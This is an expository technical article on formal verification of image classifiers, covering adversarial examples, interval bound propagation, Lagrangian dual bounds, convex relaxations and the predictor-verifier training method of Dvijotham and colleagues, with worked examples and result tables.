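# Verified Perception and Learned Verifiers for Neural Networks

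## What it means to prove a property of a vision network

A verified vision network is a neural network for images with a mathematical proof that its output is acceptable for every input in a stated set. The set might contain every picture that can be made by slightly changing the pixels in one photograph of a stop sign, and "acceptable" might mean that the network still labels the picture "stop sign". The proof covers all of these pictures, including those that ordinary testing would not try.

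Neural network verification, the field that produces such proofs, grew out of formal verification, which proves that programs and circuits do what their designers require. It took shape in the late 2010s, after researchers discovered that classifiers with excellent test scores could fail on images almost identical to ones they got right. Failures are most serious in a perception component, which turns sensor data such as a camera image into labels, positions or distances, because a car or an aircraft acts on its output. Proofs require a lot of computation, and one of the more unusual ideas for reducing it was to train a second neural network to produce them. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) did this at the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, training the two networks together.

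### Pixels, layers and scores

A vision network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. The length of the list matters a good deal for verification. Most published results come from a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | What it shows | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
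|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| SVHN | house numbers from street photographs | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
| ImageNet | photographs of everyday things | usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

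The network is a stack of layers. In the standard definition, given in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer multiplies its input list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies an activation function to the result. The multiply-and-add step, Wx + b, is an affine map. The most common activation in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Without activations, the whole network would be a single affine map, which would be easy to check. ReLUs make the network more flexible, but they also cause nearly all the difficulties described below.

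The last layer outputs one score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If s_i(x) is the score of class i on image x and y is the correct class, then the margin over each other class i is s_y(x) − s_i(x). The prediction is correct if every margin is positive.

### Why surviving attacks is not a proof

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of altered pictures, the well-known ImageNet classifier AlexNet labelled everything an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary testing had missed them because random changes almost never produce them, even though they lie very close to the original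 images. In a side experiment on MNIST, a classifier still got 51% right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but it got none right under purpose-made changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets hundreds of tiny pixel changes push a score in the same direction and add up. They also found a fast way to generate adversarial examples and trained networks on them. This method, called adversarial training, uses the worst perturbed inputs that an attack can find, and it makes networks much harder to fool.

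The usual attack, in training and in testing, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point near it. It computes in which direction each pixel should move to increase the classifier's error, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the allowed limit, and repeats:

x_next = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

Here L is the loss (a measure of error), ∇L is its gradient, η is the step size, and P is the step that pulls the input back into the allowed region. This is a hill-climbing procedure, so it can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere in the region. An attack may therefore fail only because the search missed the higher maximum.

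Published evaluations often overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the models were less robust than their papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One of the defences they examined produced scores so large that the gradient rounded to zero in almost every pixel, which left PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's answers, exposed much of the weakness.

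AutoAttack is still the standard test for RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, proposed it only as a minimum test for new defences. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that a network can withstand strong attacks even when the allowed region contains a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearly everywhere around them, then discarded every chosen point that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 known counterexamples that the attacks had missed.

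### Robustness as a precise statement

A proof needs an exact claim. The one that most of the field works on is local robustness. For an image x with correct class y and a radius ε:

for every x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε at every pixel j, and for every class i ≠ y: s_y(x′) − s_i(x′) > 0

The property holds if the correct class keeps the highest score whenever each pixel value in the image x changes by at most ε. The images x′ within this limit form the perturbation set, which here is a box centred on x.

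The radius ε is a fraction of the pixel range. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets a value stored as 120 become anything from 118 to 122, a change nobody would notice. Five choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image already make 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits, and the formula also covers all the fractional values in between, so checking the images one at a time is impossible.

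Local robustness is one example of a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for every input in a given set. Dvijotham and colleagues write specifications as inequalities on a weighted sum of the outputs. Robustness then takes one inequality for each wrong class, so a ten-class problem needs nine per image. Proving that a network recognises stop signs would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show one. Such definitions are extremely hard to write, as Bollig points out using the example of dogs, and anyone who could write one would probably not need a neural network. Robustness avoids this difficulty by using the known label of one image, so the proof holds only for inputs near that image. It does not cover the next photograph, or changes such as fog and rotation, which need richer specifications.

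A verifier is a procedure that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because its proofs hold, even though it sometimes has to answer "unknown". The 2026 edition of the annual competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

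A verifier can be sound in theory and still have bugs in its code. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to expose bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, each of which had "proved" something false. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks use finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of the run.

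Researchers grade a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a proof covering the entire perturbation set. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test images right, an attack finds perturbations that make the network misclassify 30 of those, and a verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60. The true number of robust images is between the verifier's lower bound of 45 and the attack's upper bound of 60, with 15 images undecided. This gap tends to be wide for adversarially trained networks because they resist attacks well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

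### Why exact answers are expensive

Closing that gap completely would take a verifier that is both sound and complete, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and that finding one would also give a fast method for every other problem in a large family.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued this by turning a famous member of the family into a network. In the 3-SAT puzzle one must choose yes or no for each of many variables so that every clause on a list comes out true, where a clause has the form "A or B or not C". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

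1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these results over all n clauses, so determining whether the output can reach n solves the puzzle.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between. The replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

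Their repair of the other half of the proof also shows where the difficulty comes from. If we fix each ReLU as either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is 0), the remaining problem is linear, and computers can solve it quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, and those networks are tiny compared with vision networks. Real verifiers skip most patterns, so the worst case is not typical, but it remains even when the network has a simpler shape. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved the same for networks only four neurons wide.

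The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem. A violation has a short certificate that anyone can check, but no known method gives every true robustness claim a short proof.

### Interval bounds, worked by hand

The cheap alternative is to give up completeness and compute a limit that the output certainly cannot exceed. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show both how this works and how it fails:

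f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5, for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The property to prove is f(x) ≤ 0. One can read f as the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so the property means that the wrong class never scores higher.

The property is true. For x between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is off, so f(x) = x + 1 − 1.5 = x − 0.5, which rises from −1.5 to −0.5. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are on, x cancels, and f(x) stays at −0.5. The true maximum is therefore −0.5, which satisfies the property with a margin.

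Interval bound propagation (IBP) reaches its verdict without looking at individual values of x. It passes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its new limits are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For an affine layer Wx + b, split the weights into their positive part W⁺ and their negative part W⁻. Then:

new lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

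new upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The reasoning is simple. To make an output as large as possible, set every input with a positive weight to its upper limit and every input with a negative weight to its lower limit. On the example this gives:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x + 1) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The last upper limit is 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, because the first ReLU has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. Since 0.5 is above 0, the verifier must return "unknown" even though the property is true.

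The arithmetic is correct, but f can never reach the bound of 0.5. To do so, ReLU(x + 1) would have to be 2, which requires x = 1, and ReLU(x) would have to be 0, which requires x to be 0 or less. The bound is too loose because the intervals treat each neuron's range separately, even though both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network the excess can build up, because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide.

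The advantage of intervals is speed. A verifier can compute the limits alongside an ordinary evaluation of the network, with only a small constant multiple of the computation, and De Palma ranks IBP as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. This speed later made IBP the basis of the most successful training methods. But to prove f(x) ≤ 0 without trying every on-off pattern, a verifier has to recover some of the lost connection between the two neurons. Dual bounds do this by attaching a multiplier to each layer's equation.

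## Bounding the worst case with Lagrange multipliers

Lagrange multipliers are a standard tool for optimization under constraints. They allow an equation to be violated, but add the amount of the violation, times a chosen number, to the quantity being maximized. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. That paper uses two sets of multipliers per layer, one for the affine map and one for the activation. The derivation below follows the more compact form that Dvijotham and colleagues used when they trained verifiers, which treats affine maps and activations as separate layers with one set of multipliers each.

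### The search for a violation as a maximization

Call the input x₀ and the output of the last layer x_K, and let each layer compute x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k). The specification is c·x_K + d ≤ 0 for every input in the perturbation set. For robustness, c·x_K is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and d is 0. The worst violation is then the solution of this problem:

maximize c·x_K + d

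subject to x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k) for every layer k, with x₀ in the perturbation set

If the maximum is 0 or less, the specification holds. Finding the maximum exactly is NP-hard, so the method computes an upper bound on it.

First, interval bound propagation supplies limits l_k ≤ x_k ≤ u_k for every layer. These don't change the problem yet, since every real run of the network respects them anyway. Next, the layer equations move out of the constraints and into the objective:

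ζ(λ) = maximum of c·x_K + d + Σ_k λ_k·(x_{k+1} − h_k(x_k))

over all x₀ in the perturbation set and all x_k between l_k and u_k

The dual variables λ_k contain one number for each output of layer k. The values at one layer no longer have to match those computed from the layer before, so the maximization now includes many combinations of values that no input can produce. The interval limits keep these values from growing without bound.

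### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

For any values of λ, however badly chosen, ζ(λ) is at least as large as the true worst case. When the network runs on any input in the perturbation set, the values it produces satisfy every layer equation, so every term with a λ in it is 0 and the objective equals the true output c·x_K + d. These values also lie within the interval limits, so they are among the candidates in the maximization that defines ζ(λ). The maximum is therefore at least as large as the true output for every permitted input, including the worst one.

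The proof puts no condition on λ, so the bound is valid for any choice of multipliers, a result known in optimization theory as weak duality. Poor multipliers give a loose bound, which may fail to prove a true property but, rounding errors aside, can't prove a false one.

The bound is also cheap to compute. Each x_k appears in only two places, so its share of the objective is

λ_{k−1}·x_k − λ_k·h_k(x_k)

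and one can maximize it without looking at the other layers. For an affine layer Wx + b, this expression is linear in x, with coefficients λ_{k−1} − Wᵀλ_k. The sign of each coefficient decides which limit the entry takes, as in interval propagation. For a ReLU layer, each neuron is a separate problem with one unknown, and its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0. The maximum must be at l, at u or at 0, so three evaluations suffice. Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activations, have formulas of their own.

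The input layer only requires maximizing a linear function over the perturbation set, which is also easy for some sets other than boxes. For example, if an attacker may change at most ten pixels, one computes how much each pixel could add and sums the ten largest amounts.

The remaining step is to choose a good λ. Since ζ is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, it is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The search can stop at any time, because the current λ gives a valid bound.

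### The example network again

The network from the previous section was f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5 on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with a true maximum of −0.5 and an interval bound of 0.5. Let a and b stand for the inputs of the two ReLUs, which should equal x + 1 and x. Put the multipliers (−t, t) on the first layer, (−1, 1) on the second and −1 on the last. Most terms cancel, including x itself, and the objective becomes

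−1.5 + t + [ReLU(a) − ta] + [tb − ReLU(b)], with 0 ≤ a ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1

For t between 0 and 1, the first bracket is largest at a = 2, where it equals 2 − 2t, and the second is largest at b = 0, where it equals 0. The bound is therefore 0.5 − t. The table also includes two values of t outside that range.

| t | First bracket | Second bracket | Bound on f | Verdict on f ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
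| −1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | unknown |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | unknown |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | proved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | proved |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | unknown |

The result is the interval bound at t = 0 and exact at t = 1. For 0.5 < t ≤ 1, it proves the property with a margin. The bound in every row is at least the true maximum of −0.5.

The interval bound came from pairing a = 2 with b = 0, which no single x allows. For that pair, the error terms of the first layer add up to −t(2 − (x + 1)) + t(0 − x) = −t, whatever x is. The multiplier penalizes the inconsistency between the two neurons' values, and at t = 1 the penalty is large enough to remove all the slack in the bound. Setting every multiplier in a network to zero recovers interval bound propagation, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*.

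In a deeper network, the interval limits may be far too wide. The same calculation can tighten them when applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each combination of image and wrong class. On MNIST classifiers with smooth activations, the proved error rates nearly matched the error rates that attacks could cause, up to a radius of about 2/255. They also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial proofs for a CIFAR-10 network, though they described the network as rather poor.

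### A dual whose variables are not free

Wong and Kolter (2017) had reached a closely related bound by another route in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They started from a simplification of the ReLU. If the input ẑ of a ReLU can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, its graph is a bent line. They replaced the line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

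z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

This turns verification into a linear program, which computers can solve reliably but too slowly to repeat for every image and class. Wong and Kolter therefore worked with its dual, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Most choices of the dual variables are not feasible, but a feasible set can be computed backwards from the last layer, whose variables are fixed by the specification. At each layer, the variables are multiplied by Wᵀ and then adjusted at each ReLU. A value becomes 0 if the ReLU is always off and stays the same if it is always on. If the ReLU can be either, a positive value is multiplied by u/(u − l), and a negative one by any chosen factor α between 0 and 1.

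One backward pass through the network produces such a solution. On the example network it gives the bound 0.5 − α, so α plays the same role as t. Wong and Kolter's standard choice, α = u/(u − l), equals ½ here and gives a bound of exactly 0, which is just enough for a proof.

Wong and Kolter's bound can be much tighter than simple layer-by-layer ranges. For a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 0.05, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Their bound was close to this, while the layer-by-layer range was −11.68 to 13.47.

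Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, their best bound equals the optimum of the same linear program. Free multipliers therefore don't tighten the bound, but any values for them give a valid one, including values predicted by a neural network. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) made the constrained dual more general by deriving a dual for each type of layer separately. Software can then assemble the dual of a network with skip connections, where a layer also feeds layers further ahead. They also used random projections to estimate the bound, which made the computation grow linearly with the number of hidden neurons instead of quadratically.

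### Where the bound stays loose

The triangle is the best convex description of a single ReLU, but it loses information when several ReLUs share their inputs. A small network from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, shows how much. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the sum

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 2. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so intervals allow each output to reach 2 and give a bound of 4. The triangles bound the sum by (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. No choice of multipliers in the dual above can bring the bound below 3.

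Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They proved that, for ReLU and many other activations, the free dual has the same optimum as the best relaxation that treats each activation separately. A family of fast verifiers approximates this optimum and so cannot beat it. To see whether better approximation would help, Salman and colleagues computed the optimum by solving a linear program for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

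Computing the optimum of the relaxation helped only a little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at a radius of 0.1, an exact solver with a one-hour limit placed the true worst-case error between 16.25% and 34.37%. Wong and Kolter's method gave an upper bound of 71.34%, and the optimum lowered this to 61.59%, so much of the gap comes from the relaxation itself. For a network of the same shape trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, the optimum was 17.24% and the exact error 14.45%. The barrier is serious for networks trained without regard to proofs, but training on a bound can produce networks for which it hardly matters.

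### Tighter relaxations and their cost

One way past the barrier is to reason about neurons jointly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) took a first step in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, for networks with one hidden layer. A margin can change by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute slopes anywhere in the box, and the slopes depend on which neurons are on. Finding the steepest on-off pattern is a hard quadratic problem. They relaxed it to a semidefinite program, which replaces products of unknowns with the entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Here too, any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, and one calculation per pair of classes works for every image. They trained an MNIST network and proved that no attack at radius 0.1 could push its error above 35%. Wong and Kolter proved a bound of 5.8% at the same radius, using a convolutional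 network that the semidefinite method could not handle.

The later paper by Raghunathan and colleagues removes the restriction to one hidden layer. It writes z = ReLU(x) as z(z − x) = 0, z ≥ x and z ≥ 0, and treats every product of two quantities as an unknown in one large matrix. Because the matrix contains products of different neurons, it preserves some of the links between them. On the two-ReLU sum above, this relaxation gives a bound of 1 + √2, about 2.41. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a least-squares version of the attack problem. It proves that the bound is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explains why it is usually too loose for several layers.

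Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. They used the range of each term in a ReLU's input, whereas the triangle uses only the range of the total. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the upper limits are then x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1. With the matching limits for the other ReLU, the bound on the sum is exactly 2. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add only the violated ones. Their fast version certified more images than the best possible triangle bound.

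Recent methods compromise between triangles and full semidefinite programs. SDP-CROWN (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) extends fast bound propagation with a link between neurons. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep the triangles and add a few selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their standard setting. Each product's square may not exceed the product of the two variables' squares, a small condition that takes much less computation than one on the whole matrix. They compared the three approaches on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at a radius of 0.1.

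| Relaxation | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles (linear program) | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |

The projected-gradient attack left 90.00% of the images correctly classified, so the semidefinite bound is nearly tight on this network, but computing it takes five and a half hours per image. The comparison probably favors the semidefinite bound because the network was trained with one. Maleki and colleagues also tried the relaxations from fastest to slowest for each wrong class, moving to the next class as soon as one succeeded. This matched the 86.15% in 45 minutes per image.

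The second-order method did slightly better on average than α,β-CROWN, which also splits problems into cases. On the tests that both completed, their results were within three percentage points of each other, on samples of only 200 or 300 images. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two other MNIST tests, but it was run on a 12-gigabyte graphics card with a limit of two minutes per property, so better hardware might change the result. On CIFAR-10, the second-order method took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. Both are far too slow for certified training, which needs a new bound for every image at every step.

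## Training a classifier together with a network that verifies it

A verifier that examines a finished network can report that a proof failed, but not how to change the weights to make it succeed. Certified training addresses this by computing a proved bound at every training step and adding it to the loss, so that the classifier is trained to be verifiable as well as accurate. This was slow in early 2018. Dvijotham and colleagues sped it up with predictor-verifier training (PVT), in which a second network predicts the dual variables while the classifier is still being trained.

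### Why verification during training is expensive

Exact verifiers are far too slow to use during training, which would have to run them on every image at every step. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that computing the worst-case loss exactly could take several hours or longer for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden neurons.

The dual bound takes much less computation, unless one searches for good multipliers from scratch each time. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class. At that rate, a single pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST would take about five years on one machine, and the PVT run on MNIST made 90 passes. The classifier's weights also change at every step, so the best multipliers from one pass are out of date by the next.

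Wong and Kolter avoided the search with their backward pass, so Dvijotham and colleagues are a little unfair to describe it as solving an optimization problem for every image. Most of the computation went into finding limits for the hidden neurons, which caused the quadratic growth that Wong and colleagues removed.

PVT uses interval limits for the hidden neurons, which are quick to compute but loose, and good multipliers are meant to make up for the looseness. The search problems for different images have a lot in common because they all involve the same classifier weights, so a second network can learn to map an image to nearly optimal multipliers. This is called amortization, because the work of learning the map is spread over all the training images. Each new bound then takes one forward pass through the second network and some closed-form arithmetic, and the computation grows linearly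 with the size of the classifier.

PVT uses the unconstrained dual from the previous section, which accepts any multipliers, rather than Wong and Kolter's constrained one, because the network predicts the multipliers only approximately.

### Two networks with one loss

The first network, the predictor, is an ordinary classifier with weights w that takes an image and outputs a score for each class. The second network, the verifier, has weights θ. It takes the correct label and the values the classifier computed at each layer for the unaltered image, and outputs the dual variables λ. The verifier does not receive the classifier's weights, so there is no reason to expect a verifier trained alongside one classifier to work for another.

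A fixed calculation then combines λ, the classifier's weights and the interval limits into the bound ζ on how far a wrong class's score can rise above the correct one. The loss for one image is

(1 − κ) · ℓ(P(x; w), y) + κ · log(1 + e^ζ)

P(x; w) denotes the classifier's scores, and ℓ is the usual classification loss, which measures how badly those scores fit the label y. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the proof relative to ordinary accuracy.

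The second term in the published paper is log(1 + ζ). The experiments can't have used this, because it is undefined when ζ is −1 or less, which is where the proof succeeds by the largest margin. It is most likely a misprint for log(1 + e^ζ), which is defined for every ζ. This is the standard loss for two-class classification, applied to the worst score difference that the bound allows.

Each training step then goes as follows:

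1. Take a small batch of images with their labels.
2. Run the classifier on the unaltered images, and pass interval limits for the whole perturbation set through it.
3. Run the verifier on the layer values to get λ, and compute ζ.
4. Compute the average loss L over the batch and its gradients.
5. Update both networks: θ ← θ − β · ∂L/∂θ and w ← w − β · ∂L/∂w, where β is the step size.

The update to θ improves the multipliers, which tightens the bound. The update to w improves the classifier and makes it easier to verify. Part of the gradient reaches w through the verifier, because the verifier's inputs are values the classifier computed.

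The small network from the previous sections shows how the two updates combine. Here we treat its last constant, b = −1.5, as the classifier's only weight, and the verifier learns only the multiplier t. For t between 0 and 1, the bound is ζ = b + 2 − t. At t = 0.2 the bound is 0.3, which is too high to prove the property. At κ = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to ζ is 1/(1 + e^−ζ), or about 0.574, so a step of size 0.5 raises t by 0.287 and lowers b by the same amount. The new bound is −0.274, which proves the property. Either change alone would have left the bound at 0.013, still slightly too high.

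In PVT, both networks are trained to lower the same loss, whereas in adversarial training the attack is chosen to raise the loss that the classifier is trained to lower. PVT can do this because duality replaces the search for the worst input, which is a maximization, with a bound that is minimized over λ. Training then becomes one joint minimization instead of a minimization with a maximization nested inside it. It can still get stuck in a poor local minimum, because the bound is convex in λ but not in the weights of the network that outputs λ.

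Although the two networks share a loss, the verifier cannot learn to falsely certify a bad classifier, because it outputs only multipliers, and bad multipliers make the bound looser but still valid. However, a badly trained verifier's loose bounds penalize the classifier during training for violations that no input can cause, so the classifier may lose accuracy unnecessarily.

### Three designs for the verifier

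Dvijotham and colleagues compared three verifiers. The simplest, the constant verifier, always outputs λ = 0, which amounts to plain interval propagation. It shows what training achieves without learned multipliers.

The direct verifier has a separate small network for each layer of the classifier. Each one receives the input to its layer and the correct label, passes them through 200 hidden neurons, and outputs the multipliers for that layer. It doesn't take the other layers' multipliers as input.

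Together, these small networks have more weights than the classifier. On MNIST, the classifier's first convolutional layer outputs roughly 10,000 numbers, and producing a multiplier for each from 200 neurons takes about two million weights. The whole classifier has fewer than one million. The extra weights matter only during training and verification, because the classifier runs alone when it is used.

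The backward-forward verifier lets the layers coordinate. Its design comes from the shape of the dual bound, which is a sum of terms that each involve the multipliers of one layer or of two neighbouring layers:

ζ = f_0(λ_0) + f_1(λ_0, λ_1) + … + f_{K−1}(λ_{K−2}, λ_{K−1}) + f_K(λ_{K−1})

Dynamic programming is the classical way to minimize such a chain. It starts at the far end and works backwards, recording at each stage the lowest total that the remaining terms can reach:

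F_{K−1}(λ_{K−1}) = f_K(λ_{K−1})

F_k(λ_k) = minimum over λ_{k+1} of f_{k+1}(λ_k, λ_{k+1}) + F_{k+1}(λ_{k+1})

A forward pass then chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, starting with the λ_0 that minimizes f_0(λ_0) + F_0(λ_0). At each later layer, it chooses the λ_k that minimizes f_k(λ_{k−1}, λ_k) + F_k(λ_k), with λ_{k−1} already fixed. This is like finding a short route through a series of towns by working backward from the last towns to find the shortest way onward from each one, then using those results to choose each step from the start.

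For a neural network this procedure exists only on paper. Each F_k is a function of thousands of variables, usually without a formula, so a computer can't store it. The backward-forward verifier keeps the order of the calculation and replaces its steps with learned ones. Going backwards, small networks G_k compute a summary η_k of what lies ahead, which takes the place of F_k. Going forwards, small networks E_k turn these summaries into multipliers:

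η_k = G_k(η_{k+1}, x_{k+1})

λ_k = E_k(λ_{k−1}, η_k)

The backward chain starts from the classifier's scores and the correct label, and the forward chain starts from η_0 and the image. The networks learn whatever lowers the final bound, so the summaries need not resemble the true F_k.

### Growing the perturbation set during training

Dvijotham and colleagues could not train at the full radius from the start, so they began with ε = 0 and raised it in equal steps over the first half of training.

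Training starts with ε at 0 so that the classifier can learn the task before the bound constrains it much. When ε is 0, the perturbation set contains only the original image, and each neuron's lower and upper limits equal its actual value. All the error terms in the dual vanish, and ζ is the exact score difference whatever the multipliers are. The proof term is then an ordinary classification loss. This also explains how training could work at κ = 1, the setting used for MNIST and SVHN. At κ = 1 the ordinary loss has no weight, so the classifier learns to recognise digits only through the bound. For CIFAR-10, κ was 0.5.

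A small extra penalty on the size of the multipliers pushed most of them towards zero, so that the verifier would mainly use the few that helped most. When the multipliers are zero, the bound reduces to the interval bound.

Interval propagation was also made cheaper by describing each interval by its centre c and its half-width r instead of its two ends. An affine layer then needs two multiplications by a matrix instead of four:

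new c = Wc + b

new r = |W|r

On the small example network, the outputs of the two ReLUs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1, so their centres are 1 and 0.5, and their half-widths are also 1 and 0.5. The last layer subtracts the second output from the first, then subtracts 1.5. This gives a centre of −1 and a half-width of 1.5, which is the same interval as before, from −2.5 to 0.5.

### Results on three datasets

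All the classifiers in the experiments were small by the standards of 2018, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 images were cropped from 32 × 32 to 28 × 28 pixels. PVT accepts sigmoid, tanh and other activations, but these networks all used ReLUs.

The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The attack column shows the error under projected gradient descent, and the last column shows an upper bound on the error under any perturbation within the radius.

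| Dataset and radius | Training method | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | PVT | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.01 | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
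| | PVT | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | PVT | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Dvijotham and colleagues compared PVT with Wong and Kolter's method on two datasets, and PVT did better on every measure they reported. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took five hours to train. PVT matched that network's performance in 6 minutes and reached its own best result in 20 minutes, on a somewhat faster graphics card. After adjusting for the hardware, Dvijotham and colleagues estimated that PVT was about 25 times faster.

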